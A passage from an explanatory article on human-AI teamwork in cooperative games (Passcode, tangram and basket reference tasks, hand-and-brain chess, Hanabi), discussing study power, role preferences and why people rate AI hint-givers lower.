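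Knowing the answer can make a giver's own hints seem clearer than they are. A giver thinking of a wedding speech may blame the guesser for hearing "toast" and thinking of breakfast. Zhou and colleagues found that people generally hold artificial partners less responsible than human ones, so they may criticize an AI less for bad hints. Some laboratory players in the CHI 2020 study excused WordBot in this way.

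The researchers also suggested that participants may have felt more comfortable as the giver because they were in control. A third possibility is that the agents were worse at giving hints than at guessing. Looking separately at the rounds players won could test these explanations. If people dislike AI givers mainly because of their bad hints, ratings should recover in those rounds, while a preference for being in control should persist.

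### What 199 people can show

The design had six combinations of agent and label, with about 33 people in each if the groups were equal. PETLab's description does not make clear whether everyone played both roles. If each person played only one, there were 12 combinations, with about 17 people in each. The table shows the smallest difference between the two labels that a study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting.

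| Comparison of human and AI labels | People per label | Detectable difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| All agents and roles together | About 100 | 0.4 |
| One agent | About 33 | 0.7 |
| One agent in one role, if each person played one role | About 17 | 1.0 |

In the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues, the average gap in likeability was 0.35 standard deviations. A study with 33 people per label would detect a gap of that size only about 30% of the time.

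Showing that the gap between roles differs between agents is even harder, because it means comparing two uncertain differences. The gaps for two agents would have to differ by about 1 standard deviation for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If participants played both roles, the comparison of roles would be more precise, because each person's rating of the AI as a giver could be compared with their rating of it as a guesser.

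Ashktorab and colleagues found significant variation, so either some of the differences were large or the sample happened to exaggerate them. Small studies that find significant effects often overestimate their size. The result for agent A needs particular caution because it concerns one of 18 combinations of agent, role and rating. With 18 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one significant result by luck would be about 60%. Ratings of the same partner tend to rise and fall together, so the true chance is lower, but one surprising combination is still weak evidence. The broader finding that people thought less of AI partners that gave hints is more believable because it appeared across most of the comparisons.

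### Leading and following in other tasks

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of assigning roles to a person and an AI, using a much more capable model, GPT-5.2, which can interpret images. The director saw 12 pictures of baskets in a certain order and described them. The matcher had the same pictures plus four others, and had to put the right baskets in the same order. The director's role resembles the giver's in Passcode, and the matcher's resembles the guesser's, but here both partners could write as much as they liked. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets.

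| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy over four rounds | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 32 | Rose from 80% to over 90% | Low and falling |
| Human and AI | 22 | Started lowest and did not improve | Highest of all |
| AI and human | 17 | Started at 85%, then fell by about 15 points a round | About twice as many words as human pairs |
| AI and AI | 18 | Fell from 92% to 77% | About three times as many words as human pairs |

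Both kinds of mixed pair did badly. Pairs with a human director needed many messages and still did not improve. When the AI directed, the conversation was shorter, but errors increased. After the first round, the AI sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, and it kept adding new words to descriptions that the matcher already understood. Some people asked it to clarify, found that this didn't help and gave up.

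In the study by Zeng and colleagues, people rated AI partners below 3 out of 5 on average for qualities such as helpfulness and adaptability, while human partners scored between 4.25 and 4.88. The lowest rating, 2.12, came from people with an AI director when asked whether the collaboration had improved. This fits the lower ratings of AI givers in Passcode. However, Zeng and colleagues told participants only that their partner might be a human or an AI, and most could tell which from its behaviour. The gap therefore reflects both any prejudice against AI and a reasonable response to a partner that kept making mistakes.

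The AI's decline may depend partly on its settings. The researchers had switched off its step-by-step reasoning so that it would respond quickly. When they turned reasoning on for pairs of AIs, accuracy in the last round was between 92% and 100%, compared with 77% without it. These pairs no longer fell far behind human pairs, although they still did not improve steadily across rounds. The researchers ran each of these versions at most twice and did not test them with human partners.

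*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* gives another reason why an AI might be a poor leader. In the first of its two experiments, partners took turns describing abstract figures called tangrams. A person whose partner recognizes a figure from the name "the ice skater" tends to use that name again. Both people and GPT-5 reused more of a description if it had worked, but success made no significant difference when GPT-5 was describing a figure to a person. WordBot had a similar weakness in Passcode, since it rarely took wrong guesses into account.

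The researchers decided who would lead in these experiments, whereas Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2026) let people choose in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*. They recruited 21 members of a chess club to play "hand-and-brain" chess, in which one partner, the brain, names a type of piece and the other, the hand, chooses a move for it. Before every move, the player chose one role and the AI took the other. The AI was Maia, a chess program trained to play like people, set to the level of an intermediate club player.

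Players showed no strong overall preference between the roles, choosing the hand for 609 moves and the brain for 558. They switched roles on 405 of the 1,167 moves. In interviews, many said that choosing the piece, as the brain does, gave them more control. One chose the brain to limit the number of moves the AI could "screw up", after it lost a knight through an early mistake. These comments support the idea that people like to lead, particularly when they distrust their partner. But others preferred to let the AI choose the piece when there were too many options or little time. Being the brain could also be tiring because players had to predict what the AI would do with the piece. Another player found the hand role more stressful because the AI's choice gave them second thoughts.

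Before the game, the players had said which role they would want with different partners. Thirteen of the 21 preferred to be the brain with a weaker or similarly rated partner, while 14 preferred to be the hand with a stronger one. Whether people are more comfortable in control may therefore depend on how good they think the AI is. In Passcode, the effects of the direction of communication and the choice of agent would then be hard to separate, because a player might gladly follow a skilled giver but resent a poor one.

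Being free to choose roles did not guarantee good play. Nargund and colleagues used a strong chess program to measure how much each move weakened the player's position, and found that the expected loss was about 29% greater on moves when players switched roles. Switching might have distracted players, or they might have switched because they were already in difficulty. The researchers did not find that positions just before a switch were significantly more precarious, though a position can be confusing without being precarious. All the players knew their partner was an AI, and the researchers did not compare ratings of it by role, so the study helps explain the Passcode finding but does not test it.

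### A stronger partner can be a less welcome one

In 2021, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had already tested two AI agents as people's partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a limited number of hints about the cards' colours or numbers. One agent followed rules written by people, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning. The players clearly preferred the rule-based agent, although their scores with the two did not differ significantly.

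Many players found the learned agent frustrating. Hosea Siu, one of the researchers, recalled comments such as "I hate working with this thing". Most participants considered themselves Hanabi experts, and these players were more likely to give up on the AI. Experts expect hints to follow certain conventions, so a strange hint may disrupt their play more than a beginner's. The learned agent was not designed to please people, and both agents are now old, so the result is little evidence about learned systems in general. It does show that people can reach similar scores with two partners and still have very different opinions of them.

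*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with a study of 241 people and a range of Hanabi agents. The researchers measured the agents' behaviour without human players and checked which measurements predicted people's preferences. People's scores with an agent predicted their preferences less well than some measures of the agent's own play, including how varied its actions were. A Passcode team that chose its agent by win rate alone could therefore pick one that people disliked.

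Some agents give more useful hints than others. *The Convention Gap* (2026) analyses more than 127,000 hints from Hanabi games between AIs. An agent called IGGI scored 70% on how often its hints pointed to a playable card, while another called Simple scored 49%. Yet the two gave about the same amount of literal information, as their hints ruled out 38% and 35% of the possible cards in a partner's hand. A Passcode hint can also be informative without being useful. WordBot's hint "city" for "paris" was true and ruled out most words in the dictionary, but it was little help with the next guess.

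Changing an AI's instructions can also change how it behaves as a partner. In the tangram experiments, pairs of a person and GPT-5 with ordinary instructions still chose the right figure only about 70% of the time in the last of five rounds, while human pairs reached 93%. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 99% by the fourth round. The copies' descriptions stayed at nearly 60 words and were mostly about shapes, while people soon needed only six words and usually made comparisons, such as "the ice skater".

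In the second experiment, instructions to be humanlike made GPT-5's messages as short as those in human pairs. People rated this version higher than the ordinary one on every question, and accuracy improved, though the improvement was barely significant. Human pairs were still clearly more accurate and reused more of each other's words, and people still rated human partners higher. Two copies of the humanlike GPT-5 were again very accurate with each other, even with short messages. Agents trained by self-play, such as Passcode's agent B, may similarly learn to understand each other without becoming good partners for people.
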